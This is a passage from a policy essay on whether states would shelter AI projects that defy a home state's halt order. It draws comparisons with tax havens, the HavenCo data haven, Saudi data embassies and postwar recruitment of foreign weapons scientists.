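It is hard to judge how seriously a host would take the threat of an attack. Miller wrote in 2024 that Iran had crossed many red lines in its nuclear program without triggering an attack, but the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A home state would presumably be much more reluctant to bomb a friendly country, or one with nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data center could kill foreign staff. A strike might also come too late if copies of the weights were elsewhere.

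### Paying a host to refuse

A home state can also offer a reward, which the host gives up if it shelters the project. If the reward is worth I, the host shelters the project only if E + pS > qL + I. In the invented example, the dependent host with the more promising project would gain a net 11 by sheltering it, so an offer worth 12 would change its decision. The isolated host would gain a net 1.4, so an offer worth 2 would be enough. A state that is hard to frighten may therefore be fairly cheap to pay off, but it would also have a reason to threaten to shelter a project just to collect the payment.

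*Stopping the Bomb* argues that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, who reviewed it in *Roundtable XI-9*, disagrees. He argues that a reward for stopping should have much the same effect as a penalty for continuing. Coe thinks American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they gave up their nuclear weapons programs. An offer like that gives a state no added reason to stop, however generous it is.

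The 1994 Agreed Framework shows how a conditional bargain can work for a time and then fail. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations with the United States. Miller and Narang say it was technically keeping its side of the deal in the late 1990s, although it had begun secret work on enriching uranium. The United States delivered oil late, was slow to start building the reactors and lifted few sanctions. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running the enrichment program. The freeze lasted several years, but a host that knew this history might want its reward in advance.

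For AI, the most natural reward is access to chips. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. An international agency would check that each country's rules met the standard. Within each country, companies that refused oversight would likewise be unable to gather enough chips for a frontier training run.

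Such an agreement would give governments a reason to join before any project fled, and a member that sheltered a fleeing project could lose its future chip supply. This fits Miller's finding that deterrence works best before a state commits itself. But Belfield expects that building these institutions could take years or decades. The proposal also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge numbers of the newest chips. Better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would make the proposal less effective.

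Washington used civilian nuclear technology in much the same way, offering help with power programs to countries that accepted safeguards. According to Miller, this helped persuade South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden to give up or avoid nuclear weapons programs. The offer became much less persuasive as the American nuclear industry declined and Russia came to dominate the market. Access to American chips would likewise lose its value as an incentive if host states could get good enough chips from China.

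### Trump's threat of November 20

An American proposal could weaken this bargain. President Trump said at a White House news conference on November 20, 2026, that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax." The announcement came four days after new American rules on remote access to advanced chips. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that Trump gave no details of enforcement and had not told the officials who would carry out the plan.

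Trump has threatened a large tax on US companies that build data centers abroad. He said that otherwise China would "take all of them", and he also wanted the data centers and their jobs in the United States. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he proposed a tax, not a ban, but also said his administration would not let a planned data center in Finland go ahead. It is unclear which companies would have to pay, or when. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centers abroad. *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (Inquisitr, 2026) notes that Trump named no legal authority for the tax.

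The tax could disrupt American developers' expansion overseas, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). If it did, possible host states would have less compute than they now expect, and fewer foreign branches of American companies that might keep working after a halt order. Both effects would lower p.

Among data centers abroad, Washington can most easily order those owned by American companies to stop. If local or Chinese companies built replacements, a halt order would be harder to enforce. Unless it was written broadly, a tax on American builders might not cover a project like Stargate UAE, where an Emirati company will probably own the chips.

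The tax would also reduce Washington's leverage, because a country that loses American data centers whether or not it shelters a project has less to lose by sheltering one. In the invented example, if L fell from 60 to 30, the dependent host's expected loss would drop from 42 to 21, just below its expected gain of 23, and it would accept the project it had refused. If the missing data centers also cut the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected gain would be only 13 and the host would refuse again. So the tax could make a compute haven more or less likely, depending on whether other builders replaced the missing data centers.

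## What do tax havens and data havens show?

Some small states already make money by protecting foreigners from other governments' laws. A tax haven attracts foreign money by offering low tax or secrecy, and a data haven attracts data or servers by shielding them from other states' laws. According to *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte 2024), the number of tax havens has grown from none in the nineteenth century to almost 50 today. Economists have studied which states become tax havens and what happens when larger states try to stop them. Data havens look more like compute havens than tax havens do, but few have existed and the most famous one failed.

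### Why some states become tax havens

A small country can't change the return investors could earn elsewhere. If it taxes foreign capital, some of it leaves, and local workers and landowners bear the cost through lower wages and land prices. The government would do better to tax its own residents directly instead. The argument is weaker for a country with oil or minerals, because a company extracting them can't take the deposits with it.

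Size also matters because an offshore industry draws resources from the rest of the economy, while its earnings depend little on the country's size. A large country would lose more than it gained by specializing in it, but Laffitte points out that somewhere like the Cayman Islands gives up little.

Only about 15% of the world's countries are tax havens, though by this reasoning almost every small country should be one. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) compares 41 havens from an existing list with other countries as of 2004 to find out what sets the havens apart. Its governance scores cover 209 countries and territories, including 33 of the havens. The scores combine ratings of political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption and similar qualities.

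Dharmapala and Hines found that well-governed countries were much more likely to be tax havens, even after controlling for other differences. A typical country with fewer than a million people had a 24% likelihood of being a haven if its governance was at Brazil's level, and 63% if it was at Portugal's. (The version published in 2009 gives 26% and 61%.) Almost no havens were badly governed. They think low taxes attract much less investment to badly governed countries, so those countries gain little by offering them. American companies' investments fit this explanation, since they responded far more to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones.

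Havens could instead be well governed because the money they earn as havens pays for better government. Dharmapala and Hines tested this by using the origin of each country's legal system to predict its governance, and the estimated effect of governance was at least as large as before. But Dharmapala (2023), in *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*, notes that the original study was essentially a snapshot with a fixed list of havens, and accepts that the study's result can be interpreted in several ways.

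Laffitte instead tracked the laws of 48 havens over time and gives more weight to market demand. Very small states became more likely to pass their first offshore law when rising taxes in large countries nearby increased demand for havens. A one-standard-deviation increase in this demand raised the probability by 97% for a very small country, but had no effect on a country at the 25th percentile of size. The two explanations are compatible, since demand may explain when havens appear and governance which small states succeed.

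Being a successful tax haven seems to be lucrative. Dharmapala and Hines report that havens' income per person grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4% for the world. Laffitte estimates that becoming a haven raises GDP per person by about 40% in the long run, although an earlier study by Miethe found no direct link between havens' financial activity and their local economies. Registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs only $500, plus $500 a year, but licences for financial services supplied a third of the government's tax revenue in 2020.

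A fleeing AI project would also want a well-governed host, because it would depend on that host to keep its promises.

### The price of closing the last haven

Paying havens to close becomes more expensive as their number falls. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) shows this with a model in which one high-tax state offers two havens money to give up their business. Adding threats would complicate the mathematics, but a haven would still compare what it gains by closing with what it earns by staying open.

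Suppose that residents of the high-tax state own $100 billion of capital, which the state taxes at 10%. (These numbers are invented.) Of this, $60 billion never leaves the country. Each haven has $10 billion of loyal capital, whose owners would use that haven or none, perhaps because of its language or location. The last $20 billion goes to whichever haven is cheaper. Neither haven can charge more than 10%, since its clients would then prefer to pay the tax.

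Each haven can guarantee itself $1 billion by charging its loyal clients the full 10%. To win the mobile $20 billion as well, it has to undercut its rival. It will not go below about 3.3%, because at that fee all $30 billion would bring in only the same $1 billion. In equilibrium, the havens vary their fees unpredictably between about 3.3% and 10%, and each earns $1 billion on average, so competition leaves them no extra profit from the mobile capital.

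If one haven closes, the other has no rival. It can charge 10% on its own $10 billion and the mobile $20 billion, so its profit rises to $3 billion, and it will want at least that much to close.

| Offer | First haven's price | Second haven's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, paid only if both close | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| One haven at a time | $1 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |

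The high-tax state gains tax revenue if both havens close. If it values each dollar of public revenue at $1.50, because raising money in other ways damages the economy, it would pay at most about $2.7 billion to close them. It would therefore make the joint offer and reject the sequence. Closing only one haven would leave the state worse off than closing neither, because its residents would pay higher fees to the remaining haven.

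The joint offer is cheap because neither haven can become the last one open by refusing it. If either refuses, neither gets paid and both go on competing. Both might still refuse because each expects the other to, but Elsayyad and Konrad suggest that a very small payment to a haven that accepts when the other refuses would prevent this.

When a joint offer is impossible, starting with the larger haven costs less. If the two havens had $15 billion and $5 billion of loyal capital, closing the larger one first would cost $4 billion in total, and closing the smaller one first about $4.6 billion. Elsayyad and Konrad observe that rich countries had mostly signed their agreements with smaller havens instead.

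Something similar could happen with compute havens. A project with several willing hosts could choose the one that demanded the least. If only one host were willing, the project would have to accept its terms, which might include a share of the company or a copy of the weights. In the invented example of the isolated host, a reward just above 1.4 was enough to make the host refuse the project. If the host could demand twice as much because its rivals were gone, E would rise from 3 to 6, and the home state would have to offer more than 4.4.

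A home state would therefore do better to seek promises from all the plausible hosts at once, and to make the rewards depend on everyone joining. This might be easier than it was for the tax authorities, because far fewer countries could host a frontier project than could set up a tax haven. But in the model, a single high-tax state negotiates for all the other high-tax states. If the United States wanted a halt and China did not, no joint offer could include every host.

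Closing only some compute havens would also achieve less than closing only some tax havens. A government that closes half of the tax havens at least learns about some hidden accounts, even if the rest raise their fees, as the model predicts. A fleeing project needs only one host, so closing all the others would not stop it unless the last one had too few chips.

### Where the money went

The financial crisis prompted large states to try something close to a joint threat. In April 2009 the G20, a group of major economies, told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days all of them had promised to comply, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

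Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how the treaties affected bank deposits in 13 havens, using confidential data on who held the deposits from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Swiss banks by about 11% compared with deposits that no treaty covered. Some deposits belong to companies with no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned about half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

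Most of the money that moved seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Each treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven that still had no treaty with it. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that the least cooperative havens gained from the crackdown, and they cite Elsayyad and Konrad's argument for dealing with all havens together.

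The data support part of the model. They show clients moving to the havens that remained, but not whether those havens raised their fees or would have demanded more to close. The treaties were also weak, because a government could ask only about a particular taxpayer whom it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

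Blacklists also produced quick promises and doubtful results. Dharmapala and Hines report that by 2004 an earlier OECD campaign had left only five havens on its list of uncooperative states: Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco. Yet a 2008 study by Kudrle, cited by Elsayyad and Konrad, found that the campaign had no significant effect on foreign portfolio investment in the Cayman Islands or in a wider group of havens. After the 2009 list, havens could easily reach 12 treaties by signing them with each other. Almost a third of the treaties they signed that year were of this kind, and these did nothing to help the countries losing tax.

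Later rules seem to have worked better. A 2010 American law made foreign banks report the income of their American clients without waiting for a request, and the OECD and G20 then developed a similar system for many countries. Dharmapala thinks that individuals may now have largely stopped evading tax through foreign accounts. The new rules covered far more havens at once and did not require tax officials to know whom they were looking for.

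A government that wanted other states to respect its halt orders could repeat the G20's mistake of judging success by the number of agreements signed. A host state could sign an agreement and then let a project continue while its courts considered the case. The home state would therefore need a way to check that the machines had stopped.

### HavenCo's ten customers

HavenCo's American founders wanted to shelter data the way tax havens shelter money. In 2000 they put servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. In 1968 a British court had acquitted him of firearms charges because Sealand lay outside British waters. HavenCo offered to host material that other countries banned, but it prohibited spam, drug money and child pornography.

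In its business plan, HavenCo predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. Grimmelmann (2012) found in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that the company had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The firm that ran its fiber-optic link went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, leaving HavenCo with a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

HavenCo also overestimated how many people would pay to escape the law. A company that kept its email on Sealand still had to obey the courts wherever it did business, and those courts could order it to hand over the messages. Grimmelmann argues that most potential customers were better off either complying with the law or ignoring it, neither of which required a server on Sealand.

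Sealand's rulers then became cautious. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand using legally purchased DVDs. No government had complained, but Bates's family refused because they feared that the United States would push Britain to put pressure on Sealand. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, said that the company ended up with more restrictions than an American internet provider.

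Sealand took over HavenCo that November under an agreement to restructure the company's debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his computers. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put a great deal into the company and got almost nothing back. HavenCo's website was offline by the end of 2008.

Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little." Its founders rejected other countries' laws but relied on Sealand's promises, which no independent court could enforce. They had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because a court there could close a company, but on Sealand, without courts, they were at the mercy of one family. This fits Dharmapala and Hines's finding that successful tax havens tend to be well governed.

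HavenCo was one failed start-up on a platform 120 feet long, so it can't show what a rich state would do. But a sheltered AI project would have the same difficulty with its host, and it would probably be worse, because researchers who had defied a halt order might have nowhere else to go, while HavenCo's customers could take their data elsewhere.

### Embassies for servers

A data embassy uses a treaty to give servers some of the legal immunity of an embassy. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to create the first one. It keeps copies of important state databases there so that its government can keep working if an attacker disables its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent.

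Saudi Arabia has proposed offering companies something similar as part of its effort to become a center for AI. On April 14, 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign organizations keep data, software and services in Saudi data centers under a foreign country's laws (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). In September 2026, the kingdom was still courting AI companies with computing capacity, capital and market access (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026).

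A data embassy would usually be a poor haven from its home state's halt order, because the home state's law would apply inside. An American company running its models in an American data embassy, for example, would still be subject to an American halt order. Bloomberg suggested that the Saudi law could help the United States keep control of computing power in Saudi Arabia and prevent China from benefiting, according to EnterpriseAM. Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected embassy status to help the kingdom get restricted American chips. So part of the law's appeal may be that it reassures the home state.

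The immunity could protect a fleeing project only if the embassy came under the law of another country that was willing to ignore the halt order. Even then, Saudi ministers could withdraw the immunity. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the draft law lets them end an arrangement if diplomatic relations with the guest country cease, or to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The law's provisions would normally continue to apply for another 120 days so that customers could move their data and services. That is a reasonable period for moving a company's records, but a very long one for a home state trying to stop a dangerous training run.

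Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to an undated guide by another law firm, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, so it offers no legal protection yet. The guide adds that, despite its name, the draft would not regulate AI. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* questions how practical the scheme is.

### Will AI go offshore as money did?

The security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) argues in *Offshore* that companies will exploit differences between countries' AI laws just as the rich exploit differences between tax and banking laws. In one example, a firm wants to use AI to spread false information before a neighboring country's election, but the firm's home country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, runs it in a rented Brazilian data center and sends the profits to Guernsey. Investigators would need the cooperation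 of every country in the chain.

Nussbaum expects governments to respond much as they do to money laundering, by making large companies check their customers and setting up joint investigations. But these methods have had limited success against laundering, and he doubts they will work better against AI.

Nussbaum compares software with shipping. Owners register many of the world's large ships in Panama or Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules on safety and working conditions. This continues even though ships are huge and easy to track. He reasons that software, being more mobile, should be even harder to control.

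The comparison fits a small model better than a frontier project. Panama can register a ship without building it, fuelling it or finding spare parts, but a compute haven would have to provide power and keep finding chips for as long as the project continued. Nussbaum acknowledges that the most effective AI systems are expensive and belong mainly to large firms with much to lose, but he expects models to become smaller and spread to less careful organizations. If that happens, the offshore market he describes could develop around finished models even if no state sheltered a frontier training run.

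Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the problem as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can extend its enforcement abroad or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship.

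A halt order would change the last two moves. A government that wanted the work to end everywhere would not be satisfied if the project left the home market, and it would be much less willing to tolerate evasion than a government enforcing, say, a privacy rule. It would mainly have to decide how hard to press the host state.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible international outcomes. Countries may tolerate one another's different rules, agree on common ones, follow the rules of one powerful jurisdiction, or split into separate national systems. They expect something close to the last, with governments guarding their independence over matters such as compute infrastructure but cooperating within groups of allies. *AI regulation* (2025), the article their summary draws on, also predicts that rival interests will obstruct wider agreements.

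If Lancieri and colleagues are right, a project would have a better chance of finding a host outside its home state's group of allies than inside it. Governments that had spent heavily on national compute would also dislike taking orders from abroad about how to use it, which would give them a motive to refuse a halt order. But the framework mainly explains how governments write rules for their own markets, and it doesn't cover how many would accept sanctions to protect a foreign company.

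### One client instead of thousands

A tax haven sells a legal status to thousands of clients, and each additional client costs it almost nothing. It can copy the necessary laws from a neighbor, as several Pacific havens did word for word in the 1980s. A compute haven would need a large, visible facility, imported chips and one conspicuous client. If the project failed, the host might be left with an expensive building and angry trading partners. The project's home state could also direct all its pressure at one country over one demand, instead of chasing many account holders through dozens of jurisdictions.

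Tax havens have survived partly because the states they harm can tolerate them. Laffitte found that nearby havens did not, on average, significantly reduce other countries' total tax revenue, although they shifted the burden from capital to labor. Dharmapala notes that multinational companies' use of havens is typically lawful, so many influential businesses have an interest in keeping them open. A government that had halted an AI project because it feared a catastrophe would be far less tolerant of a state that sheltered it. The chance of punishment, q in the earlier inequality, should therefore be higher for a compute haven than the history of tax havens suggests.

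The likely hosts are different too. Tax havens tend to be small and, as Dharmapala reports, poor in natural resources. A frontier project would be better off somewhere with plenty of energy and space, which rules out most of the Caribbean and the Channel Islands. The two groups overlap somewhat in Southeast Asia, where Singapore and Malaysia have large data-center industries and Johannesen and Zucman count both as tax havens. A nervous client would want Singapore's reputation for good government, but that reputation also gives Singapore more to lose by sheltering a project.

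Copied model weights are much more like money, because their holder can send them abroad quickly. If one host gave in to pressure, the holder could move the weights to another, as depositors moved money from Guernsey to less cooperative havens. Unlike a bank deposit, the weights can also be in several places at once. A home state might therefore close every site capable of frontier training and still face a long series of smaller hosts running existing models.

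## What happened when states took in foreign weapons scientists?

Researchers who fled with copied weights would be in a similar position to Germany's rocket engineers in 1945. The Allies banned weapons development in Germany that summer, so the engineers could continue their work only for another country. Several countries wanted them, including those that had imposed the ban. Other states have recruited foreign weapons scientists since then, with results ranging from a moon rocket to a false claim of nuclear fusion.

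### German engineers in America

Some of the engineers could choose their host country. Most of the leading developers of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, surrendered to the Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes one engineer who settled on the Americans because he despised the French, feared the Soviets and doubted that the British could afford the team.

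The American recruitment program, later named Paperclip, began in July 1945. The United States wanted to use the scientists' knowledge and keep it from the Soviet Union, two aims that *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes as "exploitation" and "denial". Between May 1945 and the end of 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the country through Paperclip and related programs.

The Americans were wary of their recruits at first. Many arrived without valid visas and remained in military custody. An officer reported regularly on Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, and investigators checked his private letters. In 1949 another officer took him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so he could re-enter legally. Ziegler became a citizen in 1954 and ended his career in charge of a laboratory with 400 staff.

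The United States gained a great deal over several decades from the foreign weapons scientists it took in. Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2 team, supervised the building of the Saturn V moon rocket. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, patented a way to isolate components on a chip, which helped make integrated circuits possible. America already had the laboratories and industry to use these scientists, and it was short of its own because many had left government work after the war.

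The United States had to overlook some of its recruits' pasts as well as pay their salaries. Nazi Party membership did not disqualify an applicant, and a German denazification court ended Ziegler's case because he had already left. A government that badly wanted a fugitive AI researcher might also overlook stolen weights.

American officials had less success keeping scientists from working for the Soviets, though they offered them extra rations, jobs in the United States and reopened laboratories in Germany. The Soviet Union had already taken several leading nuclear specialists, and Washington had no firm policy. An official wrote in the CIA's *Project Paperclip* that the effort was soon "almost a complete failure".

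### The Soviet deportation

The Soviet Union also began with inducements, offering German engineers good salaries, food and the chance to stay in Germany, which von Braun's team had failed to get from the Americans. Few accepted. The best-known recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight controls, who seems to have wanted to stay in Germany. The Soviets gave him a spacious house and put him in charge of hundreds of Germans who were getting the V-2 back into production.

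Gröttrup got to stay for little more than a year. In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to move the work to the Soviet Union, and before dawn on October 22 soldiers came to the engineers' homes and told them to pack. The operation took about 2,500 specialists from many industries, along with some 4,000 relatives. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) counts 152 rocket specialists among them. Each German received a document promising a five-year contract on the same terms as skilled Soviet workers. British, American and French representatives in Berlin objected, but the Allied council that governed Germany could not agree whether the Germans had gone voluntarily, and it postponed the discussion.

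The Germans were fairly well paid. Gröttrup earned 7,000 rubles a month, more than twice as much as Boris Chertok, the Soviet engineer who supervised the German guidance specialists. But working conditions were poor. At the main missile institute, the roofs leaked, engineers used equipment boxes as desks, and at least 1,832 people quit in 1946.

Even with German help, the Soviets did not launch a V-2 until October 1947, much later than they had hoped, according to War on the Rocks. One of the first rockets strayed about 180 kilometers off course. German guidance specialists solved the problem, and each German at the test site received a bonus of 15,000 rubles. About a year later the Soviets flew their own copy of the V-2, built from local materials, with no Germans at the launch.

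By then Soviet engineers had learned most of what they wanted to know. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of long-range missiles, saw the Germans as potential competitors. The authorities moved them to an island northwest of Moscow and asked them for new missile designs, but never built any. Gröttrup told visiting officials in 1948 that it was pointless to continue without experiments. Some of the Germans ended up designing boat engines, and the group suffered from depression and heavy drinking. Nearly all had gone home by the end of 1953.

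Historians still disagree about how much the Germans contributed. Chertok wrote that the rocket that launched Sputnik showed no trace of their work. Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that the rocket's conical shape closely resembles one Gröttrup's team had proposed, though the resemblance doesn't prove the idea was theirs. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Germans' ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work. The Germans' clearest contribution was helping the Soviets master the V-2, which took about two years. A host with good AI researchers of its own might also learn what it needed from a foreign team fairly quickly.

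### Perón's fusion reactor

Argentina had no one like Korolev to judge its foreign expert. In 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist, persuaded President Juan Perón that he could produce almost unlimited energy from nuclear fusion. Perón paid for a laboratory on an island in a Patagonian lake. In March 1951, the day before an important meeting of governments from across the Americas, he announced that Richter had succeeded. Perón promised to supply energy in half-liter and liter containers.

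Physicists abroad were skeptical. Argentina recalled José Antonio Balseiro, a young physicist studying in Manchester, to join a panel reviewing Richter's claim. In 1952 the panel found no evidence for it. Argentina had spent about three years and a lot of money, though it later got a respected physics institute in the nearby town, with Balseiro as its first director.

Perón's false claim also helped start a real fusion program in the United States. Lyman Spitzer, an American astrophysicist, did not believe the announcement, but it got him thinking about how to control fusion, and within months he had government money for his own design. Other countries may respond to a host's claims about a project long before they know whether it works.

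A government could check a finished AI model more easily than Perón could check a reactor, by giving the model difficult problems and looking at the answers. It would have much more trouble judging a team's promise that the next training run would produce something far better, and a team seeking protection would have good reason to exaggerate. A host without experts might greatly overestimate the chance of success, p in the earlier inequality, and accept a project that a better-informed government would refuse.

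### Egypt's German rockets

Egypt took in foreign experts who could build rockets. Two well-known German scientists, Eugen Sänger and Wolfgang Pilz, offered in 1959 to develop long-range missiles for President Gamal Abdel Nasser, who wanted them without depending on the West or the Soviet Union. They moved to Egypt in 1961 and recruited 35 experienced colleagues, according to a Daily Alert summary of an article by the journalist Ronen Bergman. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen* (2016) describes how Austrians also joined Egypt's arms program, especially its production of military aircraft. In July 1962, Nasser announced four successful missile tests.

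Israel responded by attacking the people involved. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* recounts how the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, arranged the killing of Heinz Krug, who ran a company in Munich that supplied the project. Parcel bombs maimed Pilz's secretary and killed five Egyptian workers. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening a project manager's daughter. The scandal damaged Israel's relations with West Germany, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion stopped the campaign. The Mossad's director resigned, and the new director said his predecessor had exaggerated the danger.

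West Germany did much less at first. Heinrich von Brentano, a leading member of the governing party, said he disapproved of the scientists' work but had no legal basis for stopping Germans from working abroad (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Germany Cannot Prevent Scientists from Working for Nasser, Leader Says*). Austria was equally passive. A government that had issued a halt order would have a stronger legal basis for acting, at least against its own citizens, but it would still have to persuade the host state to hand them over.

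The West German government eventually offered the scientists jobs at home. Bergman says nearly all of them accepted, perhaps because they feared for their lives. Reports from the time suggest their departure took longer. In the fall of 1964, about 125 of the 500 Germans working on Egyptian weapons were planning to leave for better-paid jobs. But more than 120 others had arrived by early 1965, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*. Paying scientists to leave did little good while Egypt could hire replacements.

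Egypt then ran short of the foreign currency it needed to pay its German scientists. It was also quarrelling with West Germany over that country's decision to establish diplomatic relations with Israel. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets*, at least 80 Germans went home in five months, partly because of German inducements.

Pilz was harder to bring back. He demanded a guarantee of the scientists' safety before they returned, and the West German interior ministry refused to give one (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn Refuses to Guarantee Safety of German Scientists Leaving Egypt*). He later left Egypt anyway, in secret. AI researchers who had defied a halt order would presumably ask for an amnesty as well as a job, so a home state that wanted them back would be wise to have an amnesty ready.

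Egypt got little for its money. In June 1966 the State Department told the American embassy in Israel that the missile program had structural and guidance problems and rapidly rising costs, according to a message published in *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1966). Israel was more worried, because it believed that Egypt needed only gyroscopes, which keep a missile on course, to make 50 or 60 missiles usable. The Americans had a reason to play down the threat, since they were trying to persuade Israel to give up the missile program it had begun in response to Egypt's. But the Egyptian program had stalled by 1967, and Egypt turned to the Soviet Union for missiles.

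### Gerald Bull's gun

Iraq's best-known foreign weapons designer was Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer who had served time in prison in the United States for illegally exporting arms to South Africa. In the late 1980s he began building Saddam Hussein an enormous gun that Bull hoped could fire satellites into orbit.

In March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his apartment in Brussels. Many people suspect Israel, but no court has convicted anyone. A few weeks later British customs officers seized sections of the gun's barrel, made by English companies, before they reached Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of what was left.

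Iraq's territory gave the project little protection, since its designer lived in Belgium and its parts came from Britain. A home state could likewise block a sheltered AI project's chip imports. Krug's case in Munich had already shown that people who work for a host state are easier to reach when they live or travel outside it.

### Russian scientists and the offer to stay

The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with little money. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments worried that the scientists would work for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and there were attempts to recruit them. In 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea.

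Iran could get help from foreign weapons scientists without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutes were increasingly training foreigners in weapons technology in Russia. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg, citing national security. Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, was later suspected of helping Iran's nuclear program. He denied this and said his work at the institute had not involved nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

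The United States and its partners responded by paying scientists to stay. Science centers in Moscow and Kyiv gave them research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The aim was again to keep the scientists' knowledge from others, but the policy was clearer than in 1945 and relocated few people.

Two surveys give some idea of how many scientists might have left. The Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov questioned staff in five closed nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises for the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001). More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber then surveyed over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. They asked the scientists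 about working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, where their research might involve weapons of mass destruction.

| Group | What they were willing to do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in nuclear cities | Would like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| Missile specialists | Would work in another country's military industry | 21% |
| All scientists in the Ball and Gerber survey | Would consider one of the four states | 21% |
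| Those with Western grants | Would consider one of the four states | 12% |
| Those without | Would consider one of the four states | 25% |

The last three figures come from Ball's 2004 talk, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* They don't quite fit together, since two equal groups at 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, but *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) also puts the total at about one-fifth. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing to go as the others. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing.

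Ball concluded that the grants worked. If they caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, the West had to fund about eight scientists to change one scientist's mind. The true effect could be smaller, because the survey was not an experiment and scientists who won Western grants may already have been more successful or more attached to the West. The program that awarded the grants also paid for the survey. The atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons are missing from the results.

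Scientists who say in a survey that they would work in North Korea may never go there. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. The record is less clear for biological weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 scientists from the Soviet program had emigrated and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

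### Could a home state pay AI researchers to stay?

Paying researchers to stay home has an advantage over threatening hosts because it lowers the chance of success for every possible host, including states that new sanctions would hardly hurt.

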